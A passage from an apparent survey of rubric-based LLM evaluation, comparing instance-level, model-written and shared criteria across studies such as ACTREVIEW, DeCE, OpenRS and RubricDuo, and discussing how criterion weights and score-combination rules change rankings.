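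### Instance-level criteria as a training signal

The choice of criteria may matter more in training than in grading, because a model in training adapts to whatever earns a reward. In *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B-Base, to review scientific papers by identifying a weakness and suggesting a concrete revision. The training data came from about 40,000 real criticisms and the replies from the papers' authors.

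The model first learned by imitating examples, then by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, it wrote eight responses to each prompt, and training shifted it towards those with the highest reward. Ma and colleagues compared three sources of reward: a judge's direct score without a rubric, a fixed rubric for the whole task, and a rubric for each paper and weakness.

GPT-5.4 wrote each instance-level rubric after looking at a human reference, a reference of its own and several of the model's attempts. Each rubric contained hard constraints and weighted requirements, and a response that broke a hard constraint scored zero. The table shows the scores GPT-5.4 later gave the trained models on the benchmark.

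| Training | Weaknesses: accuracy | Weaknesses: overall | Revisions: usefulness | Revisions: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 62.1 | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed rubric for the task | 60.0 | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Judge without a rubric | 65.8 | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Rubric for each paper and weakness | 68.5 | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

Training with the fixed rubric produced a model about as good as imitation did. This is probably because the model already met most of the generic requirements, so all eight responses earned similar rewards and there was little basis for favoring any of them. A judge without a rubric could at least respond to details of the paper. Ma and colleagues argue that a generic rubric can't specify which experiment or passage matters for a particular paper.

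However, the instance-level rubrics also had the advantage of targeting the model's actual mistakes, because GPT-5.4 wrote them after seeing its attempts. A fixed rubric based on a list of the model's common mistakes would have been a stronger baseline. GPT-5.4 also helped write the training data, supplied rewards and scored the results, so the model may have learned to produce what GPT-5.4 scores highly. People compared 200 of the final model's reviews with those of other systems and mostly agreed with GPT-5.4, but they didn't compare the reward schemes.

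### DeCE: criteria from a reference answer

Another way to obtain instance-level criteria is to extract them from an answer known to be good. Yu, Seedat and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pointwise Scores*, do this with a method called DeCE, short for Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation. It produces two scores:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{claims in the response that are relevant and that the reference supports}}{\text{all claims in the response}}$$

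$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{required points that the response covers}}{\text{all required points}}$$

According to *Thomson* (2026), a later paper from DeCE's developers, a language model extracts the recall criteria only from the part of the reference that lists required information, while the judge checks precision against the whole reference. A response therefore doesn't lose recall for omitting optional details or precision for including them.

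Suppose the reference for the warfarin question has four required points, which match the four instance-level criteria in the rubric. A short answer makes five claims, four of which the reference supports, and covers two of the required points, so its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 0.5. A long answer covers all four points but makes twelve claims, six of which the reference supports, so its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 1. The two answers might get the same single grade, although the short one needs more content and the long one needs cutting or correcting.

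On legal questions involving several jurisdictions, DeCE's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with experts' judgments, compared with 0.35 for single scores from an LLM judge and 0.12 for traditional metrics. These comparisons don't isolate the value of instance-level criteria, because DeCE also breaks the response into claims and separates omissions from errors. General-purpose models tended to have high recall, and specialised models tended to have high precision.

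### Interventional transfer: testing model-written rubrics

Evaluators who let a model write the criteria need some way to tell whether they are any good. Where an expert rubric exists, researchers usually compare the two. They may measure overlap, meaning how closely the criteria match in content, or check whether the two rubrics rank a set of responses alike. Skalnes and colleagues propose a different test, interventional transfer, which measures what happens when someone acts on the model-written rubric:

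1. A model answers a query. In the main experiment this is GPT-5.6-Terra.
2. Another model, the rubric generator, writes criteria after seeing only the query.
3. A judge grades the answer on the expert criteria.
4. GPT-5.6-Terra edits its answer as little as possible so that it passes all the generated criteria.
5. The judge grades the edited answer on the expert criteria, which played no part in the edit.

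The result is the share of missed expert criteria that the edit recovers:

$$Q^{+} = \frac{\text{expert criteria passed after the edit} - \text{expert criteria passed before}}{\text{expert criteria failed before}}$$

If an answer fails eight expert criteria and the edited version passes two of them but fails one that the original passed, $Q^{+}$ is (2 − 1)/8, or 0.125.

The experiment used 105 HealthBench queries, 15 from each of seven themes. Qwen3.8-27B, Deepseek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 each wrote a rubric for every query. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each criterion three times, and the majority verdict counted. Skalnes and colleagues reworded negative criteria as positive ones and ignored the point values, so their score is the number of criteria met.

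On the older measures, all three generators looked passable. Their results lay between 0.3 and 0.75, where 1 is the best possible, and few of the differences between them were statistically significant. Interventional transfer gave a much less flattering picture:

| Edit to the answer | Graded on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Expert criteria | Opus-5's rubrics recovered 11% of missed criteria; Qwen3.8-27B's recovered none, and Deepseek-V4-Flash's gain was not significant |
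| Pass every expert criterion | Generated criteria | Significant gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics |
| Fail every generated criterion | Expert criteria | The answer lost 55% to 70% of the criteria it had passed |
| Fail every expert criterion | Generated criteria | The answer lost 40% to 65% of the criteria it had passed |

Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics overlapped moderately with the experts' rubrics and produced a moderately similar ranking of answers. However, an answer that fully satisfied the model's rubrics was no better by the experts' standard.

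Overlap between an expert's rubric and a model's rubric is weak evidence because it includes criteria that the answer already meets. Suppose both rubrics require the warfarin answer to warn about bleeding. The expert's rubric also requires advice on cold remedies, and the model's rubric requires a summary at the end. GPT-5.6-Terra's answer already has the warning, so the shared criterion can't improve it. Adding a summary would satisfy the model's rubric but leave the expert score unchanged.

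Experts and models seem to agree on the obvious requirements and differ on the ones that a strong answer still misses. In the experiment by Skalnes and colleagues, generated criteria that the answer already passed had an average similarity of about 4.5 to the nearest expert criterion, on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with about 3.5 for those it failed. They also edited the answers for one criterion at a time. For 82% to 87% of the generated criteria that an answer initially failed, editing the answer to pass had no effect on any expert criterion.

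Overlap also depends heavily on what counts as a match. It was about 0.5 when a model rated similarity of meaning, but as low as 0.1 when one criterion had to logically imply the other. Dhole and Agichtein found that a generator trained on physicians' rubrics matched the physicians' wording more closely than one shown a few random examples, but the resulting scores agreed slightly less with the physicians' scores.

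Correlation has a different weakness. It is measured on existing answers and may not hold for the new ones a developer produces by training on a rubric. Suppose answers from three models pass 2, 5 and 8 of ten generated criteria, and 3, 5 and 7 of ten expert criteria. Both rubrics rank the answers identically, so the rank correlation is 1, but this may only mean that stronger models do better at most things. If the best answer gains a summary and a friendlier opening to satisfy the two generated criteria it failed, its expert score can stay at 7.

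Model-written rubrics look better when answers are deliberately damaged, and Skalnes and colleagues suggest using them to detect when a system gets worse. However, part of that result may come from the size of the edits. Answers edited to fail a whole rubric shrank to between 42% and 62% of their original length on average, and an answer that loses half its text will do worse on almost any medical rubric. Smaller declines might be harder to detect. Answers edited to pass model-written rubrics became 46% longer on average but still gained little.

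The test also takes the expert rubric as the standard, so an edit that adds something useful the expert forgot still gives a result of zero. The contrast between improvement and damage did not hold for Sonnet 4.6 or Grok 4.20, two of the other models whose answers Skalnes and colleagues tested.

Model-written rubrics can still be useful for training, at least with weaker models. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with rubrics that a model had written and refined. They then graded it on physicians' criteria for 500 other prompts, and its score was 20.5% higher than before training. A small model probably fails many of the obvious requirements that both kinds of rubric contain, while GPT-5.6-Terra had few of those left to fix. Tkachenko and colleagues' method also used example answers by physicians, which the generators in the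 transfer experiment didn't see.

On HealthBench, their rubrics' rankings of answers correlated with the experts' rankings at only 0.39 on average. A modest correlation came with a real gain in this study but with no gain for Qwen3.8-27B's rubrics in the other, though the two studies measured correlation on different answers.

### The cost of each prompt

Expert-written criteria for individual prompts cost more as the number of prompts grows, while a shared criterion costs the same for ten prompts as for ten thousand. HealthBench needed hundreds of physicians to write its criteria. Evaluators can reuse the criteria for every later model, so the cost per graded response falls over time. Reuse is useful only while the criteria are hard enough to distinguish between new models.

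Having a model draft the criteria can also reduce experts' work. Yu and colleagues report that experts had to revise only 11.95% of the criteria DeCE extracted. But DeCE starts from a reference answer, which someone has to write or at least approve, so some of the experts' work just happens earlier.

The share of revised criteria is also weak evidence of how many are missing, because a reviewer can spot a wrong criterion by reading it but has to think about the whole problem to notice an omission. Tkachenko and colleagues search for omissions using a step called completeness probing. One model writes an answer that satisfies every criterion in the draft. Another model, which doesn't see the rubric, lists what the answer still lacks, and the program turns relevant gaps into new criteria. A similar step searches deliberately weak answers for faults that the rubric might miss. Across four benchmarks,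 the two steps together raised the average correlation with expert rankings from 0.362 to 0.395.

This saves experts' time but uses a lot of computation. Before any refinement, the method generates five rubrics of about 21 criteria each and tests them on eight answers, with three verdicts per criterion on each answer. That comes to roughly 2,500 verdicts for a single prompt. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts review every finished rubric.

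Criteria can also be poor when experts are paid to write the whole rubric. Tkachenko and colleagues left out the chemistry section of one professional benchmark because its expert rubrics contained vague criteria and inconsistent demands for numerical precision. In the transfer experiment, the experts' rubrics were more repetitive than any of the models'. When an edit made an answer fail an expert criterion it had passed, the answer also failed at least one other criterion in the same rubric in 53% of cases. An answer can therefore lose several points for a single omission.

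### Criteria fitted to one reference answer

A reference answer reflects its author's choices as well as the requirements of the question. If a legal reference answer cites three cases, the extracted criteria may require those three, even if another case would support the point equally well. DeCE's precision score has the same problem, because a true and helpful claim can count against the response if the reference doesn't mention it.

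DeCE separates required information from the rest, which reduces the problem for recall as long as whoever marks the required parts is strict about what the question needs. For precision, it may be better to check claims against the underlying source. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) gives the judge a legal document, a question, a response and, optionally, a reference answer. The judge splits the response into separate assertions, classifies each one and adds any critical information that is missing. A correct assertion can then earn credit because the document supports it, even if the reference answer omits it. This works well for questions about a document, but the warfarin question comes without one, so the evaluator would have to supply medical guidance.

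Using several references also helps to separate requirements from one author's preferences. Ma and colleagues gave the rubric writer both a human reference and one by GPT-5.4. They treat an author's reply to a reviewer as one plausible way to fix a paper and acknowledge that other revisions may be just as good. On 50 difficult cases in which the author's reply was incomplete, the trained model extended or rejected the author's solution 66% of the time, which suggests that it had learned to do more than copy authors' solutions.

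### Valid answers that nobody foresaw

Whoever writes a criterion has to imagine what good answers will look like, even without a reference answer. One criterion in the warfarin rubric gives credit for recommending paracetamol. If the father's only symptom is a blocked nose, a sensible answer might recommend a saline spray and no painkiller, but it would fail that criterion.

HealthBench may have this problem on a larger scale. In Dhole and Agichtein's test, physicians' own answers averaged only 0.37 under the physicians' rubrics, and Tkachenko and colleagues also found that those answers score poorly. Doctors who write quickly may leave out important points, or the rubrics may require more than a competent doctor would choose to say. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so an evaluator would need other doctors to judge whether the missing points matter.

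The best protection is to state the purpose of a requirement instead of one way to meet it. Tkachenko and colleagues instruct their model to avoid criteria that are too specific to a particular solution. The paracetamol criterion could become "the response offers a remedy that suits the symptoms and is safe with warfarin". The saline spray would then pass, but the judge would have to know which remedies are safe, and instance-level criteria are supposed to supply that kind of knowledge. A workable compromise is to name the common acceptable remedies in the criterion and send any others to a person for review.

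Evaluators can also test the rubric on answers from several models before they use it. An expert reads the answers that fail and decides whether the answer or the criterion is at fault. If evaluators change a criterion after seeing one model's answers, they need to regrade every other model's answers on the new version. Otherwise the first model benefits from an exception that wasn't applied to the others.

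## Deriving instance-level criteria from shared ones

Shared criteria leave the judge to work out what a prompt requires, while good instance-level criteria take an expert time to write for every prompt. Some developers try to avoid both problems by having a model write the instance-level criteria from the shared ones.

This gives the upper levels a different job. In MTalk-Bench and the warfarin rubric, the levels sit side by side, and the judge scores a response on all of them. In the derived design, the shared criteria are instructions for writing the lowest level, and the judge scores only the criteria that result. The rubric for a prompt $p$ is then the output of a procedure:

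$$R(p) = f(M, p)$$

Here $M$ is the set of shared instructions and $f$ is the model that applies them. For the warfarin question, $M$ might contain the criterion about warning of any serious danger, which $f$ would turn into "the response warns that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin".

Unlike in the side-by-side rubric, an answer cannot earn credit twice for the same warning. But if $f$ overlooks the bleeding, no broader criterion remains to catch the omission. The evaluator also loses the shared criterion's score, which would have shown how well a model handles danger across thousands of prompts.

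### OpenRS

In *Open Rubric System*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe OpenRS, an elaborate version of this design. They call its shared instructions a meta-rubric because they guide the writing of criteria and are never used to score a response directly.

The meta-rubric has two layers. The general layer covers qualities such as accuracy, meeting the user's needs, putting the main point first and empathy, and includes a "surprise factor" for new insights. Experts wrote the first version, and an automatic search improved it. In each round, a model produces 32 edited versions by adding, deleting or changing criteria. A judge applies each version to about 2,000 pairs of responses with recorded human preferences, and the search keeps the four versions that match those preferences most often. The editing model receives only the rate of agreement, so it can't tailor a criterion to a particular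 pair.

The domain layer adds principles for a type of task, such as programming or creative writing. Developers study cases in that domain where the judge disagrees with people, edit the principles and test them on examples they set aside. Experts approve the changes. Jia and colleagues don't automate this step because running the search for every domain would cost too much.

OpenRS then compares two responses to the same prompt:

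1. The judge notes what an answer must not get wrong, including safety, key facts and the user's strict instructions.
2. It lists one to five decisive differences between the responses.
3. It uses these differences and the meta-rubric to write weighted criteria for this pair.
4. On each criterion, it gives a verdict from −2 (the first response is much worse) to 2 (the first is much better), with 0 for a tie.
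5. A program calculates the weighted average of the verdicts.
6. The judge repeats the comparison with the responses in the opposite order. If the two results contradict each other, the pair counts as a tie.

The formula for the fifth step is

$$s_{AB} = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_K v_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $v_k$ is the verdict on it and $K$ is the number of criteria. A positive result favours response A.

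Suppose two answers both advise the father not to take ibuprofen. Answer A explains the risk of bleeding but offers no alternative. Answer B kindly recommends paracetamol but doesn't mention bleeding. The judge might write these criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Verdict on A against B |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the risk of bleeding | 5 | 2 |
| Offers a safe alternative | 3 | −2 |
| Reassures a worried user | 2 | −1 |

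The score is (10 − 6 − 2)/10, or 0.2, so A wins narrowly. The advice against ibuprofen doesn't appear in the table because both answers give it.

The published prompt also has a veto. If only one response breaks a rule from the first step, the verdict on that criterion is 100 or −100. If B's omission of bleeding counted as breaking a rule, A's score would rise to 49.2, and the other two criteria would hardly matter.

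With Qwen3-235B as judge, OpenRS agreed with the reference preferences in an average of 89.4% of cases across four benchmarks. The best rival system with results on all four averaged 84.3%. That system was a reward model, trained on preferences to give each response a single score, whereas OpenRS uses an ordinary model as its judge without further training.

### What each part of OpenRS contributes

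Jia and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time, keeping the same judge. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench 2 and on a set of about 1,200 Chinese examples drawn from users' votes between chatbot answers.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | Chinese preference set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 90.7% | 82.3% |
| No domain layer | not reported | 80.9% |
| Both responses visible, but no list of differences | 88.9% | 80.6% |
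| Each response scored separately | 86.1% | 76.2% |
| Criteria from the prompt alone | 86.2% | 75.5% |
| General layer before refinement | 85.4% | 74.6% |

In the last row, only the content of the general layer changed. Refining the principles raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 85.4% to 90.7%, so a few pages of shared text can greatly affect accuracy even if the judge never scores responses against it directly. However, the judge, Qwen3-235B, also selected the winning versions of the principles during the search, so some of the gain may come from wording that suits this judge.

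On the Chinese set, the judge's accuracy was 75.5% when it chose criteria from the prompt alone, 80.6% when it could see the responses first, and 82.3% when it also listed their differences. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing the responses.

The domain layer added 1.4 points on the Chinese set, or about 17 examples. Jia and colleagues recommend this layer for open-ended requests where preferences vary. The Chinese set covers more than 40 categories, from creative writing to medical advice, and they argue that one general rubric can't anticipate what matters in all of them. They saw no benefit on RewardBench 2 or two other benchmarks, which mostly test correctness, safety and precise instruction following.

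That advice is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The "domain" was the whole Chinese set, and the developers adapted the principles using a small sample of preferences from the same domain. The gain may therefore come from the system learning what these voters like. A better test would use separate layers for medical questions and fiction, then check whether each helps only with its own prompts.

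Ties also make the small differences harder to interpret. OpenRS called 20.1% of the Chinese pairs ties, and its accuracy was 82.3%. These add up to more than 100%, so not every tie can have counted as an error. If one version of the system calls more ties than another, part of a one- or two-point difference could come from how ties are handled.

### Feedback-to-Rubrics: keeping a record of the source

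*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) includes a simpler procedure, called localization, that needs only the prompt and a global rubric. A model selects the global items that apply to the prompt, rewrites each one for that prompt and records the original item's number.

Suppose item 3 of a medical rubric requires a warning about any serious danger, and item 7 requires children's doses to depend on body weight. For the warfarin question, the model writing the criteria would rewrite item 3 to mention bleeding and label it "3". It would omit item 7 because the patient is an adult. An evaluator could later collect every local criterion labelled "3" and see how often the model being evaluated warns of danger. This recovers the shared score that the derived design otherwise loses, although the warnings will be harder to get right for some prompts.

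Yoshida and colleagues' main experiments test how to learn the global rubric, so they provide little evidence about localization. Their method starts from reviewers' comments on passages in drafts. A model infers criteria from the comments, uses them to predict what a reviewer would write about each passage, and revises the criteria where the predictions are wrong. Another model scores the predictions from 0 to 10. Across nine tasks, the average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first rubric and 4.93 after ten rounds of revision.

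The largest gains were on artificial tasks, where a model had written the comments from an existing rubric. In cybersecurity, for example, the score rose from 1.18 to 7.43. With a real reviewer's comments on students' research proposals, it rose only from 3.00 to 3.42. Recovering a rubric that someone has already written down is probably much easier than inferring an expert's unwritten standards.

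### RubricDuo: borrowing checks from other subjects

Past rubrics can also serve as the shared material. RubricDuo, the method in *From Cases to Criteria*, breaks them down into concepts such as "budget compliance" and links each concept to the criteria and prompts it came from. To write a new rubric, a model first drafts criteria using relevant concepts and complete rubrics for similar prompts. It then revises each criterion using past criteria that share its concept, even if they concern another subject.

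The second step lets the method find the hidden hotel fees. The rubric for a similar hotel request might contain only a limit on the nightly rate, but a restaurant rubric may require the total to include a compulsory service charge. Both criteria belong to budget compliance, so the model can apply the idea of compulsory charges to hotels.

The main test used *RubricBench* (2026), a set of prompts with human-written criteria and pairs of responses. RubricDuo drew on 917 of the benchmark's rubrics to write new ones for 230 other prompts. With the new rubrics, a judge picked the response that people preferred in 53.3% of pairs, compared with 47.1% when a model wrote the rubrics from the prompt alone and 75.1% with the human-written rubrics. On HealthBench, where the judge had to tell good answers from deliberately bad ones, the figures were 52.0%, 40.0% and 56.1%, in the same order.

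The links between concepts may not explain the improvement. When an ordinary search by meaning and keywords replaced them in the second step, accuracy on RubricBench was 53.0%, a difference within the noise. Revising the first draft mattered more, adding 3.2 points.

The advantage also shrank when a stronger model wrote the rubrics. RubricDuo was 9.5 points more accurate than writing from the prompt alone with Qwen3.5-flash, but only one point more accurate with Qwen3.8-flash. The stronger model apparently generated many of the borrowed checks on its own, although its rubrics were still far less useful than the human ones.

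### VisualArtifactSpec: shared criteria with new anchors

*VisualArtifactSpec 1.0* (Ouyang, Tang et al., 2026) keeps the shared criteria in the score and rewrites only their anchors for each task. Its benchmark has 211 tasks in which AI agents make or edit presentations, graphics, animations and websites. Every task is graded from −3 to 3 on each of the same 18 criteria, which cover content, organisation, visual design and delivery.

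One shared criterion concerns how the viewer's eye moves through the work. For slides at a research meeting, its anchors describe a clear order on each slide and natural pauses at the main conclusions. For educational cards that people read on their phones, they describe where the eye enters each card, how dense the card is and how quickly people can read it. The criterion has the same name and weight in both tasks, so an evaluator can average the grades across them. However, a 2 for the slides is equivalent to a 2 for the cards only if the two sets of anchors are equally strict.

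Each task also has its own yes-or-no checks for explicit requirements, so this benchmark combines both designs. The checks and the graded criteria often gave different results. Among outputs that passed every check, the graded criteria added up to 25 points or subtracted up to 5.55. On the phone cards, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both passed every check, but GPT-6.1 Sol gained 21.65 points from the graded criteria while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 5.55. Much of Claude Sonnet 5's text was only about 5 to 8 pixels high on a phone screen.

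Total scores for nine systems ranged from 42.1 to 70.5, and the graded criteria accounted for 73% of the gap between the highest and the lowest. GPT-6 Astra graded all the work and also came first. Ouyang and colleagues leave validation by people and independent judges to future work. They also didn't run the benchmark with fixed anchors, so it isn't clear how much task-specific anchors improve the grades.

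### Inherited gaps

Derived criteria can inherit gaps from the shared rubric. In the warfarin example, the shared criterion mentions dangers in the treatment the user proposes, which is ibuprofen. It doesn't lead to the advice about cold and flu remedies, some of which also contain ibuprofen. The model that writes the criteria might add that advice anyway, but only from its own knowledge. A pharmacist who writes instance-level criteria directly doesn't depend on the shared wording.

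RubricDuo's results suggest that such gaps are common. Its rubrics covered 46% of the requirements in the human-written rubrics on RubricBench and 23% on HealthBench. When it wrote HealthBench rubrics using only past cases from RubricBench, a general benchmark, coverage fell to 17%. A past case about a restaurant bill can suggest checking for hidden charges, but it doesn't supply the medical knowledge needed to write criteria for treating cord prolapse.

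Developers can use the prompt to find checks that the rubric is missing. Tkachenko and colleagues have a model list the user's requirements and write new criteria for any that the current rubric doesn't cover. The model must trace each new criterion back to the user's words. This keeps it from inventing demands, but it also keeps it from finding the cold remedies, because the user never asks about them. Tkachenko and colleagues also search model answers for omissions, which is more likely to find the remedies.

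Comparing two responses also reveals some gaps. If only one answer mentions cold remedies, OpenRS can list that as a difference and write a criterion for it, but when both omit them, the comparison misses the gap and the better of two incomplete answers wins. This is a particular risk in training, where both responses come from the same model and probably omit the same things. In Jia and colleagues' training run, the share of ties rose from about 30% to 45%, compared with 6% to 20% on the benchmarks. They attribute the higher rate to the similarity of responses from one model.

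Scoring the shared criteria directly can reveal some mistakes that task-specific checks miss. One of Ouyang and colleagues' tasks calls for an animation of three standing waves, with a marker moving on each curve. In Kimi K3's animation, each marker completed four cycles, while the curves completed four, eight and twelve. The animation passed every task-specific check because none of them compared the markers with the curves. It scored −2 on each of two shared criteria, visual encoding and rhythm, because of the mismatch.

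A gap or a repair in the shared layer affects every rubric derived from it. Adding "and in related products the user may buy" to one shared criterion could improve thousands of medical rubrics. If the rubrics were separate, an expert would have to correct each one.

### Criteria that depend on the opponent

In OpenRS, the rubric depends on the responses as well as the prompt:

$$R(p, A, B) = f(M, p, A, B)$$

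As a result, answer A may face one set of criteria against B and another against C. Suppose A only warns about bleeding, B only recommends paracetamol, and C only refers the user to a pharmacist. Each answer is better than the others on one point, and each verdict is 1 or −1. The judge chooses new weights for every pair:

| Pair | Weights | Score | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Warning 3, alternative 2 | (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2 | A |
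| B against C | Alternative 3, referral 2 | (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2 | B |
| C against A | Referral 3, warning 2 | (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2 | C |

A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no answer is best. Every verdict in the table is reasonable, and the cycle arises only because the weights change.

LLM judges can produce cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, even without new criteria for each pair. *TrustJudge* (2025) reports such cycles in ordinary pairwise judging, along with cases in which a response with a lower individual score wins the direct comparison. Writing criteria for each pair is another possible cause of cycles.

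The problem persists in training. OpenRS compares every response in a group with the same randomly chosen member, but each comparison still has its own criteria. One response may get its reward for safety and another for brevity, and the training method then treats the two rewards as if they were on the same scale.

Even so, models trained with OpenRS averaged 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 69.4 when the judge scored each response separately and 68.4 with a reward model. Training uses many comparisons, so some inconsistency may average out. The method is harder to justify for a public ranking, because the International Network's guidance calls for the same criteria for every model.

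A judge that has read both responses may also prefer one and then choose criteria that justify the preference. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that listing differences first doesn't fully prevent this. The criteria writers for *RubricBench* therefore saw only the prompt, not the responses, though they could include requirements the user hadn't stated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. *MetaRubric* (2026), a method for training with rubrics, likewise forbids its rubric writer from using candidate responses to define requirements.

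OpenRS did much worse when its judge wrote criteria without seeing the responses, which seems to count against this rule. But the human-written criteria on RubricBench also came from the prompt alone, and they gave far higher accuracy than any model-written rubric in the RubricDuo experiment. Seeing the responses may therefore mainly make up for what a model fails to anticipate, and a knowledgeable person would need it less.

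Evaluators can also compare two responses directly without writing new criteria for each pair. In *CriterAlign* (2026), a study of which code people prefer, judges that scored each response separately against a rubric predicted people's choices 47.5% to 50.3% of the time. When the judge compared the two responses on each criterion, accuracy rose to 61.8%, slightly above the 60.4% for a judge without criteria. This kind of comparison could use one rubric per prompt, as long as the criteria and weights stay the same for every pair.

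*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) uses comparisons to improve the rubric. A model proposes adding or splitting a criterion, and the method tests the change on artificial pairs of answers to the same prompt. As in OpenRS, the pairs can reveal a missing criterion, but the result is a single list for the prompt. An answer's score is the share of criteria it passes. If the evaluator finalizes the list before grading, every answer is graded on the same criteria.

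## Combining the levels into a score

After the judge has assessed each criterion, the evaluator needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one score. That rule determines how much each level counts, often without anyone having chosen the proportions. A rubric that scores all three levels side by side faces this problem, but OpenRS largely avoids it because its weighted average leaves out the shared criteria.

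### Flat, weighted and level-balanced scores

Let $x_i$ be 1 if a response meets criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $N$ be the number of criteria for the prompt. The flat score is the average over all criteria, whatever their level:

$$S_{\text{flat}} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_N}{N}$$

MTalk-Bench scores each conversation this way. The weighted score gives criterion $i$ a weight $w_i$:

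$$S_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_N x_N}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_N}$$

The level-balanced score is the average of the three levels' own averages:

$$S_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{\bar{x}_G + \bar{x}_D + \bar{x}_I}{3}$$

Here $\bar{x}_G$, $\bar{x}_D$ and $\bar{x}_I$ are the shares of general, dimension-specific and instance-level criteria that the response meets. This is equivalent to giving each criterion a weight of $1/(3n)$, where $n$ is the number of criteria at its level.

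Suppose prompt A has two general, two dimension-specific and four instance-level criteria, like the warfarin rubric. Prompt B has the same number of general and dimension-specific criteria but twelve instance-level ones. On each prompt, a response meets all the general and dimension-specific criteria and half of the instance-level ones.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria met | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
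| Dimension-specific criteria met | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Instance-level criteria met | 2 of 4 | 6 of 12 |
| Flat score | 6/8 = 0.75 | 10/16 = 0.625 |
| Level-balanced score | (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.833 | (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.833 |

The responses did equally well at every level, but the flat score is lower on B because B has more instance-level criteria. They make up half of the flat score on A and three quarters on B.

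Flat scores also depend on how finely an author divides a requirement. If the author of prompt A splits one instance-level criterion into three, that requirement's share of the flat score rises from 1/8 to 3/10. Under level balancing, the same split doesn't change the weight of the shared criteria, but the other instance-level criteria still lose weight because the requirement's share of the score rises from 1/12 to 1/6.

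Level balancing has a drawback on prompt B, where each general criterion is worth 1/6 of the score and each instance-level criterion only 1/36. One verdict on whether the answer contradicts itself then counts as much as six verdicts on medical facts. If B has twelve instance-level criteria because the question is more demanding, the extra weight they get in the flat score may be right.

The evaluator also has to combine scores across prompts. Averaging the two flat scores above gives 0.688. Pooling all 24 verdicts gives 16/24, or 0.667, because B then counts twice as much as A. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) describes an evaluation that weights its 100 tasks equally, regardless of how many criteria each has.

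Like HealthBench, that evaluation gives faults negative weights, but its judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. An answer that scores 4 on a criterion with weight 10, 2 on one with weight 5 and 3 on a fault with weight −10 earns 40 + 10 − 30 = 20 of a possible 60 points, or 33.3 out of 100.

### When the rule changes the winner

The choice between flat and level-balanced scores can also change which of two responses to the same prompt wins. Here are two responses to prompt A:

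| | Response X | Response Y |
|---|---|---|
| General criteria met | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Dimension-specific criteria met | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Instance-level criteria met | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Flat score | 5/8 = 0.625 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Level-balanced score | (1 + 1 + 0.25)/3 = 0.75 | (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.667 |

Let $\lambda$ be the instance level's share of the score, with the rest divided equally between the other two levels. X then scores $1 - 0.75\lambda$ and Y scores $0.5 + 0.5\lambda$, so the ranking flips at $\lambda = 0.4$, with X ahead below that value. On this prompt, the flat score sets $\lambda$ at 0.5, which puts Y ahead, and the level-balanced score sets it at one third, which puts X ahead.

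The better response depends on what Y got wrong, which neither formula takes into account. If Y failed a general criterion because it ruled out ibuprofen in one paragraph and suggested a dose in the next, X is safer. But most patients would be better off with Y if the criterion it failed was about grammar.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, uses a form of balancing by topic instead of scope. It grades AI agents on 101 tasks with 93 universal criteria and 36 conditional ones, which apply only where relevant. Each task has between 105 and 126 applicable criteria, in up to 12 categories. A category's weight is the same in every task, however many of its criteria apply.

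Their results show that shared criteria can raise the lowest scores. An agent that returns the input workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, because many criteria concern structure and formatting that the workbook already has. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1 in Claude Code at maximum reasoning effort, yet no agent in the study passed more than 16% of the tasks under a stricter rule. Level balancing can have a similar effect in a three-level rubric. If every model meets all the general criteria, that level adds a third of the maximum score to every model's total without helping to distinguish the models.

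### Choosing the weights

Explicit weights let the evaluator decide what matters, but people don't always assign them well. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi et al., 2026) examined 60 rubrics written by human experts. For each task, GPT-5.5 played five specialists who voted on whether each criterion was essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison, fewer specialists tended to consider the criteria with larger weights essential. The specialists were simulated, so some of these disagreements may be the model's mistakes.

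If all criteria have equal weight, several minor ones can together count for more than an important one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. An answer that names the wrong city scores higher than one that says Paris, because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing.

To address this, they ask a model which of two criteria matters more for the prompt, and repeat the question for every pair. They present each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the model picks the same criterion both times. A program then finds weights whose ratios fit the answers. Suppose the advice against ibuprofen beats two other criteria, which tie with each other, and each win means twice the weight. The weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If the answers are too inconsistent, they ask the model to reconsider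 them.

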